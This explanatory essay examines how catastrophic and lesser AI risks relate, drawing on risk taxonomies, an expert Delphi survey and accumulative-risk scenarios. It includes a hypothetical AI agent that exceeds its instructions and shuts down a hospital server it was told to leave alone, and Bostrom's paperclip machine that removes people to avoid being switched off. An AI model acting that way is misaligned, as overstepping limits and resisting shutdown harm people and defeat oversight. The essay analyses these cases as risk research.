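# How catastrophic and lesser AI risks relate, and whether narrow framings distort policy

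## What are catastrophic and lesser AI risks, and why are they treated as rivals?

Artificial intelligence can do harm on very different scales. A company may screen job applicants with software trained on its past hiring decisions, and the software may mark down women or members of a minority for years. A hostile state may use an AI model to break into the computers that run a power grid and black out a country in winter. Researchers and officials usually file the hiring tool under "AI ethics" or present harms, and the blackout under "AI safety" or catastrophic risk. Many people who work on one see the other as a competitor for attention, money and legislation. People in AI policy have long argued about whether they are right.

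A small attack similar to the hypothetical grid attack has already happened, though the national blackout has not. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, during a run of attacks on American water systems, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure. The damage was small. The hackers altered water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise such break-ins take but had not changed how they work. Iran-backed hackers reportedly shut a British power plant for four days around the same time, but nobody has shown that AI played a part. By October, Sabin was reporting new research on the same trend in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*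 (2026). The blackout therefore differs from the hiring tool mostly in size and likelihood.

### Risk, severity and catastrophe

A risk is, roughly, a possible harm together with how likely it is and how bad it would be. Everyday usage is looser. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes four senses of the word: the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, and its expected value, which is the probability multiplied by the consequence. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and each error costs an average of $500,000 in liability, the risk in this last sense is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 per consultation. Severity is the size of the consequence, here $500,000.

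Expected value can put frequent small harms and rare large ones on a single scale, but only with a way to weigh different kinds of harm and an estimate of how likely the rare ones are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people every year, and that an attack on the power grid has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000. The expected annual toll is 10,000 wrongful rejections and ten deaths. The calculation doesn't establish how many rejections are as bad as one death, and the ten deaths become a hundred if the true chance is one in a hundred. An auditor can count the rejections, but there is no record of past national blackouts caused by AI from which to estimate the chance of the attack.

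A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm above some very high threshold in deaths, money or damage to institutions. Different people set that threshold in different places. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. On the study's five-step scale, "substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" meant up to a million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms.

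These anchors do not match one another, as Saeri and colleagues concede. They suggest that a permanent slide into authoritarian rule, which is in the top severity level, may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The money anchor looks too low, since equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each death at $100,000. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards, and "inequality and unemployment" stayed above 10% even with safeguards. Readers who take "catastrophe" to mean mass death will misread those figures, because a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also qualify.

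Other scales apply strong terms to much smaller harms. In a worked example, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* assigns a severity of "critical" to biased language model output that might injure several people, physically or mentally. On the Delphi scale, a handful of casualties would be "substantial", two steps from the top. Legislators have chosen their own figures.

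Lesser harms are those that stay below the threshold in any single event, however many people they reach in total. "Lesser" refers only to the size of each event, not to how bad the harm is overall. A hiring tool that keeps a million people out of work over ten years does lesser harm in this sense, but may well be worse than many disasters. Present harms are those already happening, whatever their size. The attacks on water systems were both present and lesser harms.

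Existential risk is the extreme end of catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines it as the potential for human extinction or for an unrecoverable decline in humanity's ability to thrive, and argues that either could result from accumulated smaller disruptions as well as from a single decisive event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the definition to all intelligent life that originates on Earth. People often use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, but the two differ enormously in scale. A million deaths would be about one person in eight thousand. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which measures something different from the panel's 10%.

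### Four distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

For years researchers sorted AI risks by time rather than size. "Near-term" issues included privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car accidents; "long-term" issues centred on machines with human or superhuman intelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these labels were doing at least four jobs at once, sometimes within a single definition. They separated them as follows:

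- Capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come immediately or much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether the issue is fairly well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether to consider impacts of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree, and only capabilities and impacts have to do with time. The two opening examples come out like this.

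| Dimension | Biased hiring tool | AI-assisted attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems | Current systems for small attacks; a national blackout may need stronger ones |
| Impacts | Immediate for the applicant, possibly lasting for a whole group | Immediate, with a recovery of unknown length |
| Certainty | High, where an auditor can compare outcomes between groups | Fair for small attacks, low for a national blackout |
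| Extremity | Small per decision, possibly large in total | Small so far, potentially catastrophic |

The blackout is supposed to be the "long-term" worry, yet its effects would arrive within hours. The hiring tool's effects may last longer, if it shapes who gets to build a career and whose children grow up with money. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two-way split had led researchers to neglect the long-lasting effects of current systems, and they placed most of their own work in that category.

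They also suspected that much of the hostility comes from a trade-off between certainty and extremity. Very large events are rare, so evidence about them is thin. People who insist on solid evidence therefore mostly study frequent, smaller harms, while those who insist on size have to rely on conjecture. A single label such as "serious risk" hides which of the two someone is prioritizing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids this by giving each risk separate entries for evidence and severity. For false and synthetic content, for instance, the evidence entry records continued spread and unreliable detection, while the severity entry records substantial actual harm.

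Sorting risks more carefully would not end the disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone point to moral disagreements over whether we have special obligations to people alive today, or to the worst off among them. They also point to factual disagreements over how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not exist yet.

### How the camps formed

The names "presentist" and "futurist" come from *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018). Baum traces the futurists back to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems, and researchers came to fear that discussing more ambitious AI would damage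 their reputations. Discussion of advanced AI revived, with funding and celebrity attention, after deep learning began to produce results and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

The backlash was quick. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that fear of superintelligence was a distraction from the discrimination that developers were already building into algorithms. The same year, researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone use this exchange as their example of two sides talking past each other. In their view, the two sides really disagreed about how important and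 feasible it was to work on the problem already.

According to Baum, one group of futurists reasons that if every life counts equally, and far more lives lie in the future than in the present, then whatever shapes the long run matters more than nearly everything else, including racial bias in criminal sentencing. Baum notes the irony that opposition to racial bias rests on the same principle of equality. Many presentists were computer scientists who had no particular view about social harm and wanted to work on systems they could test.

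Baum therefore proposed dividing people instead by whether they develop AI for its intellectual interest or for the benefit of society. The second group would include both presentists and futurists, who could cooperate on professional norms, policy, and technical work that makes any AI more beneficial. This common ground does not settle which grants a funder should make, and Baum accepts that members of the group would still disagree about which impacts to address, as people do in ordinary politics.

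Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar appeal in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), calling the perceived disconnect a mistake. They argued, partly on practical grounds, that people concerned with the long term should care about the policies, research directions and collaborations set up for today's problems, because these could strongly affect how later problems turn out. People concerned with the short term could also use the long-term side's forecasting and contingency planning.

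### The public statements of 2023

These papers were written for specialists, but the dispute reached a much wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but also whether it should let machines spread propaganda and automate away jobs. The first work they cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models.

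Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: worker exploitation and data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

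"None" is too strong, because the signatories had asked for watermarking and had objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", though they offered nothing on exploited workers or stolen data. Gebru and colleagues also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" moves responsibility from companies to their products, and that the people AI systems affect most, such as immigrants, gig workers and artists, should have a say in what happens. These objections are harder to answer. A reader could accept every probability in the pause letter and still raise them, and they fall outside all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions.

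Positions hardened over the spring. Kasirzadeh recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were different from his own and not "existentially serious". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by urging people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to present problems.

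On 30 May Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make preventing extinction by AI a "global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention harms already felt across the world, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that these must be addressed too.

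*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website fast.ai, argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they did not believe this, the matter was hardly urgent. This argument is strong against an executive who expects the danger within a year or two, but much weaker against someone who expects it later and thinks preparation takes a long time, a point Dafoe and Russell made in 2016.

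In June, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that people can worry about two things at once. They added a rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. They suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound for ignoring a threat to the whole species. Both have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were hardly neutral, but the rule can be judged on its merits. Their first objection is weaker than it looks, because an agency with a fixed budget may have to cut one programme to pay for another.

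The camps have overlapped more since then. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter covering both present and future harms. In March 2026 the institute promoted a declaration that warned against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, a harm that Gebru and colleagues had accused it of neglecting. From the other camp, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts long-term risks as serious and objects only when superintelligence receives outsized attention while existing models already need governing.

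### Three questions in one quarrel

In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby argues that governments should deal with both kinds of risk and should not accept limited resources as a reason to choose between them. This position is attractive, but Ashby gives the same answer, "both", to several different questions.

Whether the risks are connected is a question about causes. Price and Connelly suggest that if algorithms that addict people to their devices worsen a mental health crisis, society will cope less well with every other threat. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that the risks are also linked through the policies and institutions that people build now.

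Crawford and *Nature*'s editors wrote as if attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other, while Price and Connelly wrote as if it need not. None of them measured the effect, although researchers have since tried. The effect could also differ between newspaper space, research money and a legislature's time.

Deciding which risks deserve priority requires evidence about their likelihood and severity. It also requires value judgements about how to weigh a small chance of an immense loss against a smaller loss that is certain, and about what living people owe to those not yet born.

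Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The hiring tool and the grid attack might both result from companies releasing software before anyone has tested it properly, yet still compete for the same few inspectors. Public alarm about the grid might also bring in money for inspecting hiring tools, but a government would still have to decide which to inspect first.

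## Do the categories of AI harm exclude one another?

AI harms do not divide neatly into lesser ones, such as bias, fraud and lost privacy, and catastrophic ones, such as cyberattacks, engineered diseases and uncontrollable machines. The quarrel between the two camps makes it sound as if they do, but a government can't simply go down a list of harms and mark each one as lesser or catastrophic. In late 2025, a panel of experts estimated how bad each item on a long list of AI risks compiled by researchers could get. On average, they gave every item some chance of catastrophe, though that result needs careful interpretation.

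### How researchers sort AI risks

People can classify risks by cause (such as a criminal act or a software failure), by domain (the area of life or technology in which the harm appears, such as privacy or employment) or by severity. A category of one kind doesn't exclude a category of another, because the same event has a cause, a domain and a severity. A fire brigade, for example, might record one fire as arson, as a house fire and as a fatal fire.

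The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues introduced in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). By 2026, their public database held 1,725 risks taken from 74 existing frameworks. They sort the risks using two taxonomies, neither of which includes severity. The causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These now contain 24 subdomains, one more than in the first version.

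Slattery and colleagues gave each risk the single domain label that fitted best, which makes the categories look mutually exclusive. Saeri and colleagues, who built their Delphi survey on the 24 subdomains, are inconsistent about whether the categories exclude one another. In a supplement on design decisions, they describe the taxonomy as "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive". In a footnote, they write that Slattery and colleagues did not treat the domains as mutually exclusive, and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The footnote is the better description, because a risk labelled with one domain can still belong to others.

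Other researchers sort risks by cause but use different categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, meaning society-wide effects such as lost jobs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides causes into misuse, misalignment, and systemic risks. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted, is narrower than malfunction, which also includes unreliability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* grades severity separately, from individual and local harms through catastrophic ones, which affect about 10% of the world's population, to existential ones.

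Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveyed more than a dozen schemes for categorising AI risks and found their categories "fairly subjective". Chin prefers to describe each risk on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI was too capable or not capable enough, and whether the harm spreads beyond the parties directly involved. Placing a risk on these dimensions also takes judgement. For example, Chin codes chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as mostly affecting the parties directly involved, although most victims of a released pathogen would be bystanders.

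Shared vocabulary can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes cyberattacks as malicious use, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "cyber offence" as a systemic risk.

### One attack sorted six ways

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal gang tells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to secretly copy patient records from a hospital. The agent copies 1.2 million records. To reach the last batch, it shuts down a server that the gang had told it to leave alone, and the hospital loses its admissions and medication systems for four days. Two patients die after ambulances take them to hospitals further away. The hospital loses $30 million, and investigators trace the shutdown to the agent exceeding its instructions.

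| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the attack belongs |
|---|---|---|
| MIT subdomains | Domain | Weapons and cyberattacks; loss of privacy; AI pursuing its own goals; arguably dangerous capabilities |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause | Theft: human and intentional. Shutdown: AI, and no human intended it. Both after deployment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Cause | Malicious use (the theft) and malfunction (the shutdown) |
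| Grey and Segerie | Cause, then severity | Misuse and misalignment; a local harm |
| Chin | Seven dimensions | Humans and AI acting together; good at breaking in, bad at keeping to limits; harm spreads to outsiders |
| Delphi scale | Severity | Severe, the fourth of five levels |

The attack in the last row is rated "severe" only because of the stolen records. On the Delphi scale, two deaths, a hospital unable to function and a $30 million loss are all "substantial", the third level, while a breach of more than a million people's data is "severe", the next level up. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says the experts had instructions to use the highest level where several kinds of harm applied. If the gang had stolen 900,000 records, the attack would be rated "substantial", even with the same two deaths.

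If the gang were replaced by a security firm that the hospital had hired to test its defences, and the damage were the same, the table would no longer list malicious use, but the severity rating would not change. If the gang were still responsible but the agent broke in through a supplier whose software runs in thousands of hospitals across several countries, all the cause and domain labels would stay the same, while the harm would move towards the top of the severity scale. In this example, a "catastrophic risk" is a large version of an ordinary type of event.

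### What the 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how likely the large versions are, which an invented attack can't show. Members came from 37 countries and needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. They gave ratings and reasons in September 2025, then had two rounds to revise them, in October and November, with AI-written summaries of some of the comments. All three rounds were completed by 214 people, and the researchers published the results in June 2026.

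Participants rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios covering the five years to late 2030. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description brief, so participants may have pictured quite different policies.

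The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm, from deaths and financial loss to privacy and democratic norms. Discrimination has its own column, where "apartheid-like conditions" count as severe, and systemic oppression on a global scale counts as catastrophic. The highest level in the privacy column is a total surveillance state.

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for some of the risks. The figures for environmental harm (17%) and false information (7%) come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press account of the study, and the rest come from Saeri and colleagues.

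| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

The order of the upper rows means little, since the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. Under business as usual, 18 risks were at 10% or more. With mitigations, all 24 risks were still above 5%, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and five stayed above 10%. Those five were the four in the table at 11% or 12% and the risk of inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

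The study also gives each risk an average severity score, which hides some of this because risks with the same average can have different chances of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score is calculated by numbering the severity levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each by its probability. The risk from competitive dynamics and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks both average 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 16.6% and 21.0%, respectively.

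The experts differed widely in their individual comments. One panellist on discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe and none on catastrophic, and worried that biased systems could shut whole groups out of jobs, housing or health care. Another thought that the harm from AI discrimination would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year even with safeguards. A third wrote that a privacy catastrophe was possible but rare, because someone would have to link data from several sectors and exploit it for a long time.

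The averages still don't divide the list into catastrophic and lesser risks. Experts put substantial probability on the middle of the scale as well as the top. Discrimination and cyberattacks can both cause harm of different sizes, and "catastrophic" refers to the upper end of each range. If a ministry assigned "bias" to one office and "catastrophe" to another, catastrophic discrimination would fall to both offices or to neither.

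Overlap also makes the estimates unsafe to combine. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85). MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against any such total because the categories overlap and the risks are not independent. A worldwide version of the hospital attack would count under at least three categories. If all the categories covered the same few events, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the largest single estimate.

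### How far to trust the figures

Whether a harm counts as catastrophic depends on how losses are counted towards the $100 billion threshold. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", which some participants took to mean the total over that period. One panellist, writing about misinformation, treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, which is $100 billion spread over five years. Another, whom PPC Land quotes, pointed out that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the damage exceeds $1 million. It comes to $10 million, which is "substantial" on the scale. If two million such workers lost a year's pay, the total would be $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the same scale.

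Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after pilot testing, partly because estimates already put the damage from some risks, such as cybercrime, above $10 billion a year. This left a gap in the scale above "severe", which stops at $10 billion. A harm costing $10 billion every year would total $50 billion by 2030 and fit none of the levels.

So some of what the panel rated as catastrophic is probably a sum of lesser harms rather than a single catastrophic event. This supports the view that lesser harms can matter as much as disasters, but not the view that discrimination or job loss could cause a sudden disaster. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider a 10% risk of catastrophe intolerable. The comparison suits an AI-designed weapon reasonably well. It suits two million people losing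 a year's work less well, because that harm is not a single event like a meltdown or a plane crash.

The mismatched anchors also build value judgements into the scale. A reader who reserves "catastrophe" for mass death could accept all the experts' predictions and still deny that discrimination can be catastrophic, and more data would not settle that disagreement. The top level also covers everything from a million deaths to the end of humanity, so the figures can't show which types of harm might lead to extinction.

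People who choose to study a danger may overestimate it, and some of the specialist groups that gave the ratings were small. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, 100 for discrimination and 106 for privacy. One question offers a partial check, because everyone on the panel saw all 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, and both had also scored near the top with their own specialists. Other risks ranked very differently on the two measures. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth by severity.

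Averages can also mislead. If 90 experts give a risk no chance of catastrophe and ten give it 50%, the average is 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the top of the scale, so an average above 5% for every risk doesn't mean that a typical expert put every risk above 5%. One of the 24 risks, "AI welfare" (the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer), hardly fits the scale, which has no column for it. The researchers left it out of their charts because participants struggled to rate it.

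Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, compared with their own panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Different definitions could explain much of the gap. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, while the Delphi panel's threshold was one million deaths, or a large enough loss of money or freedom. Both sets of numbers could be right, in which case at most about one in sixty of the catastrophes that the panel expected from dangerous capabilities would kill 800 million people (0.35 ÷ 21.5).

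The forecasters may also have been different kinds of people. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That allows a tenfold difference, and the Metaculus question uses different thresholds again. Someone would have to ask both groups the same questions on the same scale to find out how much of the gap comes from definitions.

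The percentages are therefore weak evidence about how much to worry. The point about categories is better supported, because it doesn't depend on the percentages being accurate. Even if every figure were ten times too high, discrimination and cyberattacks could each still cause harm on many different scales.

### Where the categories stay distinct

The MIT list includes both harms and risk factors, which make harms more likely but are not harms themselves. Loss of privacy is a harm. "Competitive dynamics", the race between developers or states to build and release AI first, is a risk factor, as is "governance failure". Grey and Segerie leave race dynamics out of their three causes for this reason and call it a "risk amplifier". Mixing harms and risk factors inflates counts such as "18 of 24". If a company rushes to release a model that helps someone build a weapon, that one disaster belongs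 under three entries: competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

Causal categories help people decide what to do before or after an event. In the hospital case, the police would look for the gang, while the agent's developer would want to know why the agent ignored a limit. For intentional harm, Chin lists checks on who is buying access to a model, and for unintentional harm, analysis of what failed. Categories by domain may be more useful to a hospital manager. The Delphi panel rated health care as highly vulnerable to discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance on AI, whereas for finance it stressed fraud and security flaws.

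Stable categories also let researchers count incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, sorts them by the MIT subdomains, with 253 under lack of capability or robustness, 193 under fraud and manipulation, 115 under discrimination and 105 under false information. Of these common failures, only false information was among the five risks that the Delphi panel rated most severe. Such counts depend on filing rules, because if someone recorded the hospital attack only as a privacy breach, a researcher counting misaligned agents would miss it.

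The types may also respond differently to safeguards. In the Delphi study, environmental harm and competitive dynamics both started at about 17%, but with mitigations environmental harm fell to 12% and competitive dynamics to 7%. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher starting points have more room to fall, but that can't explain this difference because the two risks started at about the same level. The difference might instead come from the small number of people who rated environmental harm, or from the different policies people had in mind. If it is real, it would matter to a government choosing where to spend.

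The types of harm are probably most distinct at the existential end. An engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond anyone's control could conceivably kill everyone, whereas a biased hiring tool could not, at least by itself. One Delphi panellist similarly thought toxic content was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years unless something else, such as widespread institutional collapse, compounded it. Sorting harms into finer categories won't show how plausible such combinations are, because that depends on what causes them.

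## How can lesser harms lead to a catastrophe?

A lesser harm can lead to a catastrophe in at least three ways. It can grow, as when a fault in software used by thousands of hospitals spreads from one hospital to all the others. It can be a risk factor for a different disaster, as when false claims about vaccines leave people exposed to the next pandemic. Or it can combine with many other harms until a society is too weak to absorb a shock it would once have survived.

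Each route needs its own evidence. Someone who thinks a failure will grow has to explain what connects the places it would reach and why nobody would stop it from spreading. Someone who calls a harm a risk factor has to show that it changes the odds of a disaster with a separate cause. Someone who expects harms to accumulate has to explain why people wouldn't repair the damage as fast as it appeared.

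Failures outside AI show that small harms can grow into large ones. Kasirzadeh cites research on the 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe to show how the loss of one power station can spread through a whole grid. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that if many essential institutions depended on the same AI models, they could fail together. They also caution that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances.

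### Current AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) looked for ways existing AI could lead to existential catastrophe without a further breakthrough. They took the idea of a risk factor from Toby Ord. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity by itself but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

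One proposed route starts with the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies tune it to hold attention, which favours posts that make people angry and leaves the public more divided and worse informed. Elected politicians then find it harder to compromise on laws against large dangers. In a pandemic, fewer people trust the authorities enough to quarantine or accept a vaccine. The software doesn't create the virus or cause political deadlock by itself, but it could make the outcome worse.

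Another route starts with rivalry between states. A government that fears falling behind in AI may skip safety precautions and spend less on other dangers, while its rivals grow more suspicious of it. That could raise the risk of nuclear war, biological weapons and someone building an advanced AI system that nobody can control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat AI-assisted hacking as part of this route because they think it adds to existential risk mainly by worsening relations between states.

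They drew all these links in a diagram and found that rivalry between states was linked to five of their six sources of existential risk, while surveillance of citizens was linked to only one, a repressive regime that nobody can remove. They call conclusions drawn from such counts "speculative at best", which is right, because the diagram doesn't show how strong each link is. For example, the link from training AI models to climate change rests partly on an estimate that training a single language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That many flights would not noticeably change the climate.

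Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also set aside the ways AI might help people deal with the same dangers, so they can't say whether current AI raises existential risk overall. The early steps of their routes, such as disinformation on social media, are well documented, but the later steps are mostly conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki note that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path.

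### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh contrasts two accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or does damage from which humanity can't recover. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine removes people because they might switch it off, and takes over factories and power supplies because it needs materials. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nobody is strong enough to stop it.

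Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total. The argument's four steps come from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A hypothetical bank run illustrates them.

1. Perturbation: something small goes wrong. Fraudsters use AI to fake a video in which a bank's chief executive admits that the bank is insolvent.
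2. Propagation: the disturbance spreads along existing connections. Social media users share the video, and automated trading programs sell the bank's shares.
3. Amplification: the effects feed on themselves. Customers see the share price fall and withdraw their money, which weakens the bank and makes the video look true.
4. Threshold: the system changes abruptly. The bank runs out of cash and closes, and its customers start to wonder about other banks.

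Both hypotheses involve these four steps, but the details differ. In the decisive version, the perturbation is a single superintelligence whose influence can reach almost everything. In the accumulative version, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt the part of society they are connected to, and the disruptions reinforce one another. For example, one fake video probably wouldn't ruin a sound bank, since its managers could deny the story and the central bank could lend it cash, but after ten years of fakes, customers may no longer believe the denial.

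### The "perfect storm MISTER"

To show how an accumulative catastrophe might happen, Kasirzadeh describes a "perfect storm" in 2040 that combines the MISTER risks: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and its figures are assumptions.

In this imagined 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Criminals can use household devices to get into people's homes and to launch attacks on national infrastructure.

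Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Citizens who have stopped trusting public information hinder efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

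The scenario makes it easy to see how distrust or unemployment could make a short crisis longer and much worse, but it is a less convincing example of small harms adding up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh writes elsewhere that in a fragile world a "modest perturbation" could be enough to cause one, but an attack that blacks out much of three continents is far from modest and would itself count as a catastrophe on most scales. The story mainly illustrates how lesser harms can make a catastrophe harder to survive, which is close to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's idea of a risk factor. The imagined world also contains private laboratories designing deadlier pathogens, which could cause a decisive catastrophe on their own, though they play no part in the ending.

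Other researchers have also distinguished decisive from accumulative risks. Grey and Segerie apply the distinction to systemic risks, and class mass unemployment and the concentration of power as accumulative. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to the much smaller effects of repeated conversations with a chatbot, and describes its scenario as illustrative. The concept has proved useful for sorting risks, but its popularity is not evidence that society is approaching a collapse.

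### Gradual disempowerment

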